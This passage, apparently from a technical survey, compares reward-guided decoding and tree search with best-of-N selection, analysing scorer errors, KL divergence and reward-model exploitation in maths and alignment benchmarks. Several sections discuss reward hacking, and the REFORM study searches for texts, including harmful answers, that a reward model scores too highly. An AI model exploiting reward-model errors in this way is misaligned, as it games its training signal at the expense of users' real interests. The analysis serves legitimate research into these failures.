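To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues checked which prefixes could still have led to a correct answer. They had the base model finish each prefix 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and counted it as valid if any attempt succeeded. In searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates, 77% to 89% of failures happened because the outcome value model had ranked every valid prefix too low to be kept. In the rest, the base model hadn't written a valid prefix at some step. These figures are approximate, since a prefix with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 44% chance of failing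 all 16.

Two of their remedies reveal more about the scorer. The first picks prefixes at random, with probabilities based on their scores divided by a temperature. At a temperature of 10, a prefix with a score of 1 is only 1.1 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0, so the choice is almost random. Yet on MATH this raised the share of selections that kept a valid prefix by 6.1 percentage points. If a quarter of the candidates are valid, eight picked at random will include at least one valid prefix 90% of the time. For nearly random selection to do better than the scorer's top eight, those eight must often all have been invalid.

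The second remedy is to complete each prefix once and score the finished solution with the *same* scorer. This kept a valid prefix more often than scoring the prefix directly, by 1.7 points on MATH and 1.8 on GSM8K. A single random completion is a noisy measure of how likely a prefix is to lead to a correct answer, so the improvement is fairly direct evidence that the prefix scores are inaccurate.

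### Search against best-of-N on 23 problem sets

Coverage doesn't measure whether search returns worse answers. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested this directly in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of problems, from school arithmetic to the AIME competition.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
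|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes kept | 71.8% | 202 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

Beam search wasn't significantly worse than best-of-8, but it used 2.5 times as many tokens. Greedy search was significantly worse at both settings, and more than tripling the number of candidates per step didn't help. At least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the scorer missed many correct answers even when the solutions were finished.

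Monte Carlo tree search finishes solutions from promising prefixes and uses the scores of the finished solutions to decide where to continue. One set of multiple-choice science questions lowers its average considerably. Tree search scored 31.7% on that set, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Over the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%, though tree search used eleven times as many tokens overall.

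Cinquin and colleagues blame unreliable prefix scores. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a perfect value function would predict the outcome less well when more of the solution is unwritten. The average solution had fewer than ten steps, so the 0.37 comes only from longer-than-average solutions, which may belong to harder problems. The lack of improvement from 6 to 20 candidates is better evidence, since more candidates should help a search that has an accurate scorer.

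### When a dead end gets the highest score

Joo and Klabjan provide a theory of these failures. They call a prefix viable if it can still lead to the right answer. Any other prefix is a dead end. The score of a prefix is its true value plus a bias and random noise:

$$\hat V(s) = V(s) + \beta(s) + \varepsilon(s)$$

The theory assumes that the bias β is bounded and that the noise ε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent between candidates. It also assumes that neither the bound on the bias nor σ increases as the solution gets longer, because a nearly complete solution is easier to judge.

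A greedy search goes wrong when a dead end outscores every viable candidate. Theorem 1 gives a minimum probability for this. With m viable candidates and n dead ends, for any number a,

$$P(\text{dead end wins}) \ge \Phi(a)^m\,\Big[1-\Phi\big(a+\Gamma/\sigma\big)^n\Big]$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Γ is the largest advantage, including bias, that any viable candidate has over any dead end. The proof sets a cutoff score. The first factor is the probability that no viable candidate gets noise above aσ, which keeps them all below the cutoff. The second factor is a lower bound on the probability that at least one dead end gets enough noise to pass the cutoff.

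Suppose that one candidate is viable and 15 are dead ends, each worse than the viable one by exactly σ. The best choice of a gives a lower bound of 49% on the failure rate. The exact rate is 74%.

More dead ends mean more chances for one of them to score very high. In this example, the viable prefix wins 55% of the time against 3 dead ends but only 26% against 15. Joo and Klabjan conclude that generating more candidates may not solve the problem.

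However, this comparison adds only dead ends to the pool. If one candidate in four is viable, 16 candidates include four viable ones, and one of those gets the top score 67% of the time. With equal, normally distributed noise, a larger pool from the same base model therefore improves the choice, just as more drafts do in best-of-N under the same assumption.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, make a similar argument and derive a maximum useful number of candidates:

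$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\Big(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where Δ is the difference in quality between correct and incorrect candidates. Beyond this number, they expect search to do worse than a single sample. Their model also assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many there are, and the conclusion doesn't follow even then. At Δ = σ the formula allows fewer than three candidates. But with 16, the highest-scoring candidate is correct 26% of the time, while one picked at random is correct only 6% of the time.

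The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 5,975 questions from ten subjects. Beam search with a process reward model, keeping four prefixes at each step, raised accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2% for Mistral, from 59.2% to 65.4% for Llama and from 71.7% to 75.1% for Qwen. When the search scored prefixes by the model's own confidence in its text instead, it lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. The baseline was a single sample, so these gains don't show that search beats best-of-N.

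A search can keep more prefixes without generating more. If it keeps w prefixes, it loses the right answer only when at least w dead ends outscore every viable prefix. In the example with one viable prefix and 15 dead ends, keeping four prefixes instead of one raises the chance of keeping the viable one from 26% to 61%.

A search must keep at least one viable prefix at every step, so its risk of failure grows with depth. If it has a 10% chance of discarding its last viable prefix at each step, the chance that it still has one is 35% after 10 steps and 12% after 20, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. To have a 90% chance after 20 steps, it would need to reduce the risk per step to about 0.5%.

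Such a search can still do much better than a single unguided solution, but many independent solutions are harder to beat. Suppose each step the base model writes has an 80% chance of keeping a solution viable. One unguided solution is then correct about 1% of the time, while a set of 64 independent solutions includes a correct one 52% of the time. To match that, the search would have to cut the chance of ruining the solution at each step from 20% to about 3%. This could explain why search in Yu and colleagues' experiments started ahead of independent sampling and then fell behind.

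Joo and Klabjan write in their abstract that dead ends become more likely to get misleadingly high scores as the reasoning gets longer. But their paper assumes that noise stays the same or shrinks with depth. Depth instead increases the probability that the search has already lost every viable prefix.

The theory also makes errors look more final than they are. Almost any wrong step is viable by the paper's definition, because the next step could be "That was a mistake" followed by a correct solution. The definition is more useful if "viable" means the base model has a reasonable chance of recovering. A base model that often corrects its own mistakes would then have fewer dead ends.

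### Keeping a varied set of prefixes

If a scorer overrates one line of reasoning, it will probably overrate several versions of it, and these can fill all the places in a beam. Joo and Klabjan therefore penalize the search for keeping similar prefixes. Their method, maximin search, chooses the set of m prefixes that maximizes

$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}}$$

where both sums run over the chosen prefixes, $s_i$ is the score of prefix i, and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two prefixes, from 0 to 1. The similarity comes from the process reward model's internal representations.

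Suppose B = 1 and the search can keep two prefixes. Two nearly identical prefixes score 5.0 and 4.9, and an unrelated one scores 4.5. Maximin search subtracts a penalty from each pair's total, and the penalty is larger when the prefixes are similar. The similar pair gets 9.9 − 2 = 7.9, while the 5.0 prefix and the unrelated one get 9.5 − 1.41 = 8.09. The search therefore keeps the more varied pair, although its total before the penalty is lower.

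If similar prefixes have similar scoring errors, the square-root term times B is the largest total error that the chosen set could have. The penalty therefore makes the search pick the set with the best worst case, which gives the method its name. Theorem 1 instead concerns noise that is independent between candidates, where choosing dissimilar prefixes would give no special protection.

Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search with two small base models and a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. Here are the accuracies, in percent, on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. N is the number of candidates per step, except for best-of-N, where it is the number of finished solutions.

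| Base model | N | MATH-500: best-of-N | Beam | Maximin | AIME: best-of-N | Beam | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

The paper reports average relative gains of 17% to 35% for maximin search over ordinary beam search, but its results table gives averages of only about 3% to 28%, depending on the base model and N. The largest gains come from AIME, which has 30 problems a year. An increase from 8.9% to 16.7% is a relative gain of 88%, but amounts to solving two or three more problems. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4.

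Maximin search was the best method in 10 of 16 comparisons and tied for best in another 4. It added less than 1% to the running time. In a test on 100 problems with artificial noise added to the scores, its accuracy fell by 1.4%, compared with 12.7% for beam search.

Ordinary beam search isn't always less accurate than best-of-N either. It was more accurate on all four benchmarks with Phi-3.5-mini and N = 64, but in only one of eight comparisons with the Qwen model, by 0.1 points.

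### Losing a good prefix and wasting effort on a bad one

A scorer can mislead a search by underrating a good prefix or overrating a bad one. The two errors often occur together because a beam holds a limited number of prefixes, so an overrated prefix takes the place of a better one. If a bad prefix survives alongside a good one, the search wastes some computation but can still find the right answer. Once the search has discarded its last good prefix, however, more computation won't help unless the base model recovers from the mistake in a surviving prefix.

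Greedy best-first search shows how much harm the second error can do by itself. It never discards a prefix. At each step, it extends whichever unextended prefix has the highest score, even if that means returning to the beginning of the solution. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, it generated eight times as many tokens as best-of-8 but finished a solution only 53% of the time. The search can keep returning to early prefixes with high scores, whereas beam search extends every partial solution it keeps.

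Keeping more prefixes, or a more varied set, makes the search less likely to discard good ones, but it also spreads the computation over more bad ones. Monte Carlo tree search can return to a neglected prefix, which makes an early mistake less final, but it uses many more tokens.

### Scoring progress instead of prospects

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that searches waste effort partly because they score partial answers with a value function, which estimates the chance of success from everything written so far. A weak step can therefore get a high score because it follows a promising beginning.

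In their example, one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step that extends a different prefix raises it by 0.20. Suppose the first goes from 0.55 to 0.50 and the second from 0.25 to 0.45. A search that can keep only one of them by value will keep the first, even though that step made things worse. Setlur and colleagues propose to give credit for *progress* as well:

$$\text{score} = Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q_\mu(s,a) - V_\mu(s)\big]$$

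Here $Q(s,a)$ is the base model's chance of success after adding step a to prefix s. The bracketed term is how much the step changes the chance of success for a second model μ, called the *prover*. If the prover has the same chances as the base model and α = 1, the scores are 0.45 and 0.65, and the search keeps the second prefix.

This choice is debatable, because the first prefix still has the better chance of success, regardless of past progress. If the values were exact and the base model wrote the rest without further search, value alone would be the right criterion. Setlur and colleagues defend progress as a way to explore, because it keeps the search from continuing only the prefixes that already look good. Using progress also helps when the scorer overrates a prefix and all its continuations by the same amount, because the error cancels in the difference.

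A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost any prefix, and a very weak one from almost none, so neither is much use for judging a single step. Suppose a step doubles the base model's chance of success from 5% to 10%, and the prover succeeds if any of K attempts does. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises by about 16 points, from 18.6% to 34.4%. With K = 100, it rises by only 0.6 points, because the prover almost always succeeded already.

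Setlur and colleagues report that beam search with such scores was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. They used Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The two methods used different scorers, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of scoring unfinished solutions. Still, it shows that the weak results of Cinquin and colleagues need not apply to every process reward model.

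### From reasoning steps to single tokens

Some of these findings should carry over to token-level guidance by preference models. Early prefixes are hard to score in any kind of text, and a scorer trained on one model's writing can fail on another's. The finding that scorers work better on finished continuations is also relevant to ARGS, whose reward model scores fragments.

The survival calculation is less likely to apply to helpful replies. A maths problem usually has one right answer, which a wrong step can rule out for good, whereas a helpful reply can take many forms and its reward is a matter of degree. Most poorly chosen tokens make a reply slightly worse or make no difference, so it would be wrong to assume that each of 128 tokens carries a 10% risk of total failure. An opening that commits the reply to a false claim or a harmful answer is more like a wrong step in a maths problem.

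Two of the remedies have no effect on a decoder that writes a single text. When maximin search keeps only one prefix, its penalty is the same for every candidate, so it picks the one with the highest score. Progress measured with the same value function ranks candidates in the same order as value does, because they all extend the same prefix and the decoder subtracts the same number from each. Maximin search could help only if the decoder kept several prefixes at once, and progress only if the decoder did that or used a different prover.

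Step-level beam search uses the base model only to propose candidates, then ranks them by score alone. Token-level decoders such as ARGS and token-wise Controlled Decoding also count the base model's log probability when ranking, which protects them from reward exploitation only while the reward weight is moderate.

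## Is token-level guidance exploited more than choice among finished outputs?

Rashid and colleagues ran the fullest side-by-side test in their paper introducing PARGS, which trains a reward model on prefixes as well as whole answers. They compared PARGS, ARGS and Controlled Decoding with best-of-N at N = 10, and scored 100 samples from each method using a separate whole-output reward model that had not guided PARGS.

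### Token-level guidance often gets less reward

The base model for TL;DR was GPT2-large, fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. For UltraFeedback it was Zephyr-7B. The table gives average rewards with standard errors.

| Method | TL;DR | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided top-k sampling | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |
| ARGS | 1.57 ± 0.21 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
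| PARGS | 2.36 ± 0.20 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |

On UltraFeedback, best-of-10 raised the average reward by 1.33 over unguided sampling, compared with 0.39 for PARGS and 0.19 for ARGS. On HH-RLHF, with Llama-2-7b as the base model, best-of-10 averaged a reward of 0.17, while PARGS, the best token-level method, averaged −0.88.

PARGS scored slightly higher than best-of-10 on TL;DR, and the difference was significant in a paired test (p = 0.008). But when Rashid and colleagues later tested FaRMA on the same dataset, PARGS barely beat ARGS, so its strong earlier result may depend on the setup.

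GPT-4 also compared PARGS's responses with those of the other methods. Each cell gives the percentage of wins, ties and losses for PARGS.

| PARGS against | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding | 75 / 0 / 25 | 52 / 8 / 40 | 53 / 13 / 34 |
| ARGS | 73 / 0 / 27 | 49 / 11 / 40 | 42 / 23 / 35 |
| Best-of-10 | 55 / 0 / 45 | 36 / 11 / 53 | 29 / 19 / 52 |
| DPO | 59 / 1 / 40 | 27 / 14 / 59 | 65 / 7 / 28 |

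GPT-4 preferred best-of-10 to PARGS on the two datasets where best-of-10 had the higher reward. The 55–45 split on TL;DR could easily be chance, since two equally good methods would differ by at least that much in more than a third of tests with 100 comparisons.

The reward comparison may overstate how well best-of-10 performs. The paper says that best-of-10 picked the best draft "according to the reward model", without saying whether this was the same model that later judged the results. If it was, best-of-10 directly optimized the score used to judge it. GPT-4's verdicts don't have this problem, and they still favour best-of-10 on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

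Best-of-10 also used more computation. By the paper's count, it takes ten times as much as writing one unguided answer, while PARGS takes 5.3 times as much on TL;DR and 1.5 times on HH-RLHF. Best-of-2 would be a fairer comparison. If the rewards of different drafts are roughly normally distributed, best-of-2 gets 37% of the gain of best-of-10, or about 0.49 on UltraFeedback. That is more than PARGS gained, although the difference is within the margin of error.

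None of this looks like successful exploitation of the reward model, because most of these guided texts didn't get high rewards. The most likely cause is the prefix scores, which led the decoder to texts that the whole-output reward model gave mediocre scores.

Low reward alone doesn't prove this, since the reward weight may simply have been too small. For PARGS on TL;DR, though, a larger weight eventually made things worse. With ten candidates per token, the average reward rose from −0.02 at w = 0.5 to 3.88 at w = 1.5 and w = 2, then dropped to 2.65 at w = 2.5. (These averages are higher than the one in the main comparison, for reasons the paper doesn't explain, so only the trend is useful.)

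Exact prefix scores could not produce such a drop in the reward that they are based on. Under the target distribution $p^*$, the average reward changes with the weight at a rate of

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r] = \mathrm{Var}_{p^*}(r) \ge 0$$

The variance can't be negative, so a larger weight should never lower the average. The drop therefore suggests prefix-score error, unless the model that guided the decoder and the one that scored the summaries ranked the best ones differently. A longer shortlist also hurt PARGS at most weights. Going from 10 candidates to 15 lowered the average at w = 1.5 from 3.88 to 2.07, as one would expect if some of the extra tokens had scores that were too high.

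A test on English-to-German translation measured quality without a reward model, using BLEU, which compares a translation's wording with a reference translation. Greedy decoding scored 31.7, ARGS 29.4 and a greedy version of PARGS 33.2. The uncertainties are all above 3 points, so the loss for ARGS may be noise. Even if it is real, the BLEU scores are not enough to tell whether the reward model overrated bad translations or the scores for unfinished translations were wrong.

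### Choosing blocks of text

Blockwise decoding uses prefix scores to choose among short stretches of text, so it lies between token-level guidance and choice among finished outputs. It becomes best-of-N when the block is as long as the whole answer and the scorer is accurate. Mudgal and colleagues compared all three approaches in their 2024 paper on Controlled Decoding, an early study that used a small PaLM 2 model.

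They plotted each method's win rate over the base model, as judged by a larger PaLM 2 model, against its KL divergence. For helpfulness and harmlessness, best-of-N had the best trade-off, blockwise decoding came next, and token-wise decoding was only slightly better than fine-tuning. In a summarization test that left out token-wise decoding, blockwise decoding again did worse than best-of-N.

The result was different when the reward was the length of the response. Blockwise decoding with the CD-Q scorer matched best-of-N, and choosing among 6 versions of each block worked about as well as choosing among 50 complete drafts. Token-wise decoding also had a better trade-off than the fine-tuned models. A length reward measures length exactly, and length may be easier than quality to predict from the beginning of a response. Guiding unfinished text can therefore work well when the scorer is good.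 For helpfulness and harmlessness, the scorers were less accurate than the reward model even on finished responses.

In their plots, Mudgal and colleagues used measured KL divergence from the base model for token-wise decoding but upper bounds on it for best-of-N and blockwise decoding. An upper bound is never below the actual divergence, so the true advantage of best-of-N over token-wise decoding is at least as large as the plots show.

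The bounds are less helpful for judging block size. Smaller blocks had a worse trade-off, but this may be partly because the bound adds a fixed amount for every block, however little choice the block offers. Suppose each block is one token, the decoder chooses among four samples, and the base model gives the most likely token 99% probability. Even if the scorer scores all the other tokens higher, the true KL divergence for that block is only 0.025 nats, while the bound adds 0.64. The finding that shorter blocks work worse is therefore less certain than the finding that best-of-N beat token-wise decoding.

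### How far token-level guidance can reach

Token-level guidance didn't beat best-of-N at the same KL divergence because best-of-N is already close to the highest average reward possible at that divergence. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the maximum gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which the target distribution achieves. Best-of-10 gains 1.54σ at 1.40 nats, where the maximum is 1.67σ. Even perfect prefix scores would improve on best-of-10's gain by only about 9%.

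The real difference is that token-level guidance can go much further from the base model without writing more drafts. Suppose guidance adds an average of 0.1 nats per token. This is a modest shift, equivalent to changing a choice between two equally likely tokens from 50–50 to 72–28. Over 200 tokens it comes to 20 nats. To reach 20 nats by the usual formula, best-of-N would need

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N} = 20, \qquad N \approx e^{21} \approx 1.3\ \text{billion}$$

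Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparison to divergences below 10 nats because models showed significant signs of overfitting beyond that.

If the prefix scores were exact and rewards stayed normally distributed in the far tail, a divergence of 20 nats could raise the average reward by 6.3 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for best-of-1,000. Training data for reward models rarely includes such extreme answers, so token-level guidance could in principle exploit errors that best-of-N would almost never reach. Inaccurate prefix scores make this exploitation less likely because they lead the decoder away from high rewards.

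Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, developed a method that has the longer reach without any prefix scores. Their method, AISP, adds a random vector $v_t$ to the base model's internal output at each position $t$, just before the layer that computes token probabilities. It generates n complete responses, scores only the finished texts, and uses the rewards to update the average $u_t$ of the vectors it will draw next:

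$$u_t \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar w_i\, v_t^{(i)}, \qquad \bar w_i \propto \exp\Big(\frac{r_i}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t^{\top} v_t^{(i)}\Big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response i, σ is the size of the random changes, and λ determines how strongly the update favours high rewards. The second term corrects for the higher chance of sampling vectors near the current average. After several rounds, AISP returns the highest-reward response from any round.

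Kanai and colleagues report that AISP achieves higher rewards than best-of-N for the same number of samples. This shows that a decoder can influence every token without scoring unfinished text. Any exploitation by AISP would have to come from reward-model error. Higher reward doesn't show whether the answers are better, though. AISP penalizes large changes, partly to limit reward hacking.

### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

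A decoder can reach a KL divergence of 20 nats from the base model without exploiting the reward. Suppose the base model chooses evenly between "can't" and "cannot", and the decoder always writes "cannot". Each choice adds 0.69 nats, so 29 of them add up to about 20 nats without making the text any better or worse. In best-of-N, all of the KL divergence comes from selecting complete answers by reward, while in token-level guidance some of it can come from small errors that don't affect the reward.

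A decoder can also do a lot of harm while staying very close to the base model, since raising the share of harmful answers from 1% to 10% takes as little as 0.14 nats of divergence.

Gao and colleagues had the same difficulty comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning. The calculation of 1.3 billion drafts therefore shows how far token-level guidance can go toward unusual texts, but not how much it exploits the reward model.

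### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses token-level guidance to find texts that a reward model misjudges. Its framework, REFORM, looks for good responses with low rewards and bad responses with high ones, then adds corrected examples to the reward model's training data. The guidance comes from running an ordinary reward model on unfinished text, as in ARGS.

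They trained Mistral 7B reward models on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and took 512 test examples from each. A search succeeded if the reward model scored a new version of the good response below the original bad response, or a new version of the bad response above the original good one. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked that the rewritten good responses were still good and the rewritten bad ones still bad.

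REFORM found misjudged versions of good responses more often than random edits or prompting a language model to change a particular quality did. It found misjudged versions of bad responses about as often as those methods. Pathmanathan and Huang plot these success rates but don't give exact values. Allowing ten or more candidate tokens at each step instead of five uncovered more mistakes among bad responses but made the text less readable.

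The examples show how large the mistakes can be. One refusal with garbled spelling got a reward of −3.6, while a harmful answer to the same question got 0.7. In another case, a harmful answer full of misspellings got 6.0, although neither of the original responses scored above 3.4.

Token-level search can therefore find serious errors in whole-output rewards, even when it relies on scores for unfinished text. This is evidence that such scores are not useless, although the training objective does not constrain them. Readability fell as the shortlist grew, so some of the errors came from text that the base model would rarely write.

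Unlike ordinary guidance, however, REFORM was built to find mistakes. For good responses it pushed rewards down, the opposite of what guidance normally does. For bad responses it started from a model that already tended to write them. The original reward models were also fairly weak, choosing the preferred response in only 63% of test pairs from HH-RLHF and 69% from BeaverTails. REFORM was compared with edited text rather than best-of-N, so the results don't show how many of the same errors would have turned up in a large sample of ordinary drafts.

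In the version published in July 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang report that the corrected reward models were 35% to 45% more robust on average. The added training examples lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs only slightly, by 0.6 points on HH-RLHF and 1.7 points on BeaverTails.

Pathmanathan and Huang also considered whether a reward model that doesn't penalize strange text would encourage it. They argue that this isn't a problem for best-of-N because the base model writes every candidate, and ranking them can't introduce garbled words. By the same argument, a reward model flaw that is harmless in best-of-N could matter for token-level guidance, which can make rare words common.

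### Which failures need a prefix score?

The table separates failures that best-of-N can also produce from those that depend on scoring unfinished text. "Shared" means the failure can occur with either approach, though not necessarily equally often.

| Failure | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Quality falls while the reward keeps rising | Best-of-N in tests by Gao and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues; ARGS in tests by Wang and colleagues | Shared |
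| Guidance makes answers longer | Blockwise decoding in tests by Mudgal and colleagues | Shared |
| Unusual text gets an undeserved reward | REFORM; best-of-512 in tests by Yu, Wu and Block | Shared, if the base model can write the text |
| The whole-output reward falls as guidance gets stronger | Controlled Decoding with Llama3-8B-Instruct | Prefix-specific |
| The best answer's opening scores below a worse one | Counterexamples from Rashid and colleagues | Prefix-specific |
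| The decoder writes an opening that it can't finish well | The story with "hamburgars" | Prefix-specific |
| Contradictory scores push the text further off target as it gets longer | Theory and small tests by Rohatgi and colleagues | Prefix-specific |
| A search discards its last good partial answer | Step-level search in mathematics | Prefix-specific |

The failures the two methods share come from errors in the whole-output reward, and they also occur outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, as N grew, best-of-N increasingly picked robot actions with overly optimistic scores. Soft best-of-N, which chooses less strictly by score, helped only modestly at N = 75.

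Length is a less certain case of exploitation. When Mudgal and colleagues guided a model towards helpfulness and harmlessness, the responses also got longer. Adding a penalty for length stopped this but lowered the win rate. The extra length may have been useful, or the PaLM 2 judge may have rated responses higher for being longer, as the reward model did.

A fall in whole-output reward is the clearest sign of a prefix-specific failure, because increasing N can't lower the expected reward that best-of-N uses for selection. The evidence for the other prefix-specific failures needs more careful interpretation, because it includes constructed counterexamples and mathematics problems as well as ordinary language.

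Some failures probably involve both kinds of error, such as the high-reward ARGS answers that GPT-4 rated below unguided ones in Wang and colleagues' tests. The reward model scored these finished answers too highly, which can also happen with best-of-N. But inaccurate scores for unfinished text may have led the decoder to answers that the reward model was especially likely to misjudge, and best-of-N might not have found those answers.

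### Comparing quality at equal reward

One way to isolate the effect of token-level guidance is to compare its outputs with best-of-N outputs that have the same whole-output reward. If independent judges rate the guided outputs lower, the reward overstates their quality more than it overstates that of the best-of-N outputs.

The PARGS experiments include one rough comparison of this kind. On TL;DR, PARGS and best-of-10 had similar rewards (2.36 and 2.20), and GPT-4 preferred PARGS 55% of the time. This gives no sign that the token-level outputs were worse than expected from their rewards. But the comparison covers only one dataset, and the two sets of summaries may have had very different KL divergences from the base model.

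On HH-RLHF, PARGS and DPO had similar average rewards (−0.88 and −0.79), but GPT-4 preferred DPO in 59% of comparisons and PARGS in only 27%. The reward model may have overrated PARGS, as would happen if guidance exploited its errors, but it may also have underrated DPO. The result is a reason for caution when using reward to judge guided text. It is not evidence that best-of-N is safer, because DPO changes the model's weights rather than choosing among finished outputs.

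A stronger test would record the prefix scores during decoding, the reward of each finished output, and an independent measure of its quality. A brief search found no study that measured all three on the same guided outputs. Rashid and colleagues compared whole-output rewards and GPT-4's preferences, and REFORM checked final rewards against independent judgments, but neither reported the prefix scores that led to each output.

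Best-of-N studies score only finished outputs, not prefixes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, three reward models each selected from up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a separate gold model scored the selections. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model gave its own selections the highest normalized scores of the three, but the gold model gave them the lowest. This shows reward-model error, but not whether token-level guidance with the same reward model would have made the error worse.

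The bracket experiment by Rohatgi and colleagues comes closest to the missing test. They tracked the scores of unfinished strings and checked whether the finished strings were correct. But correctness was also the reward, so no bad answer could have a high true reward.
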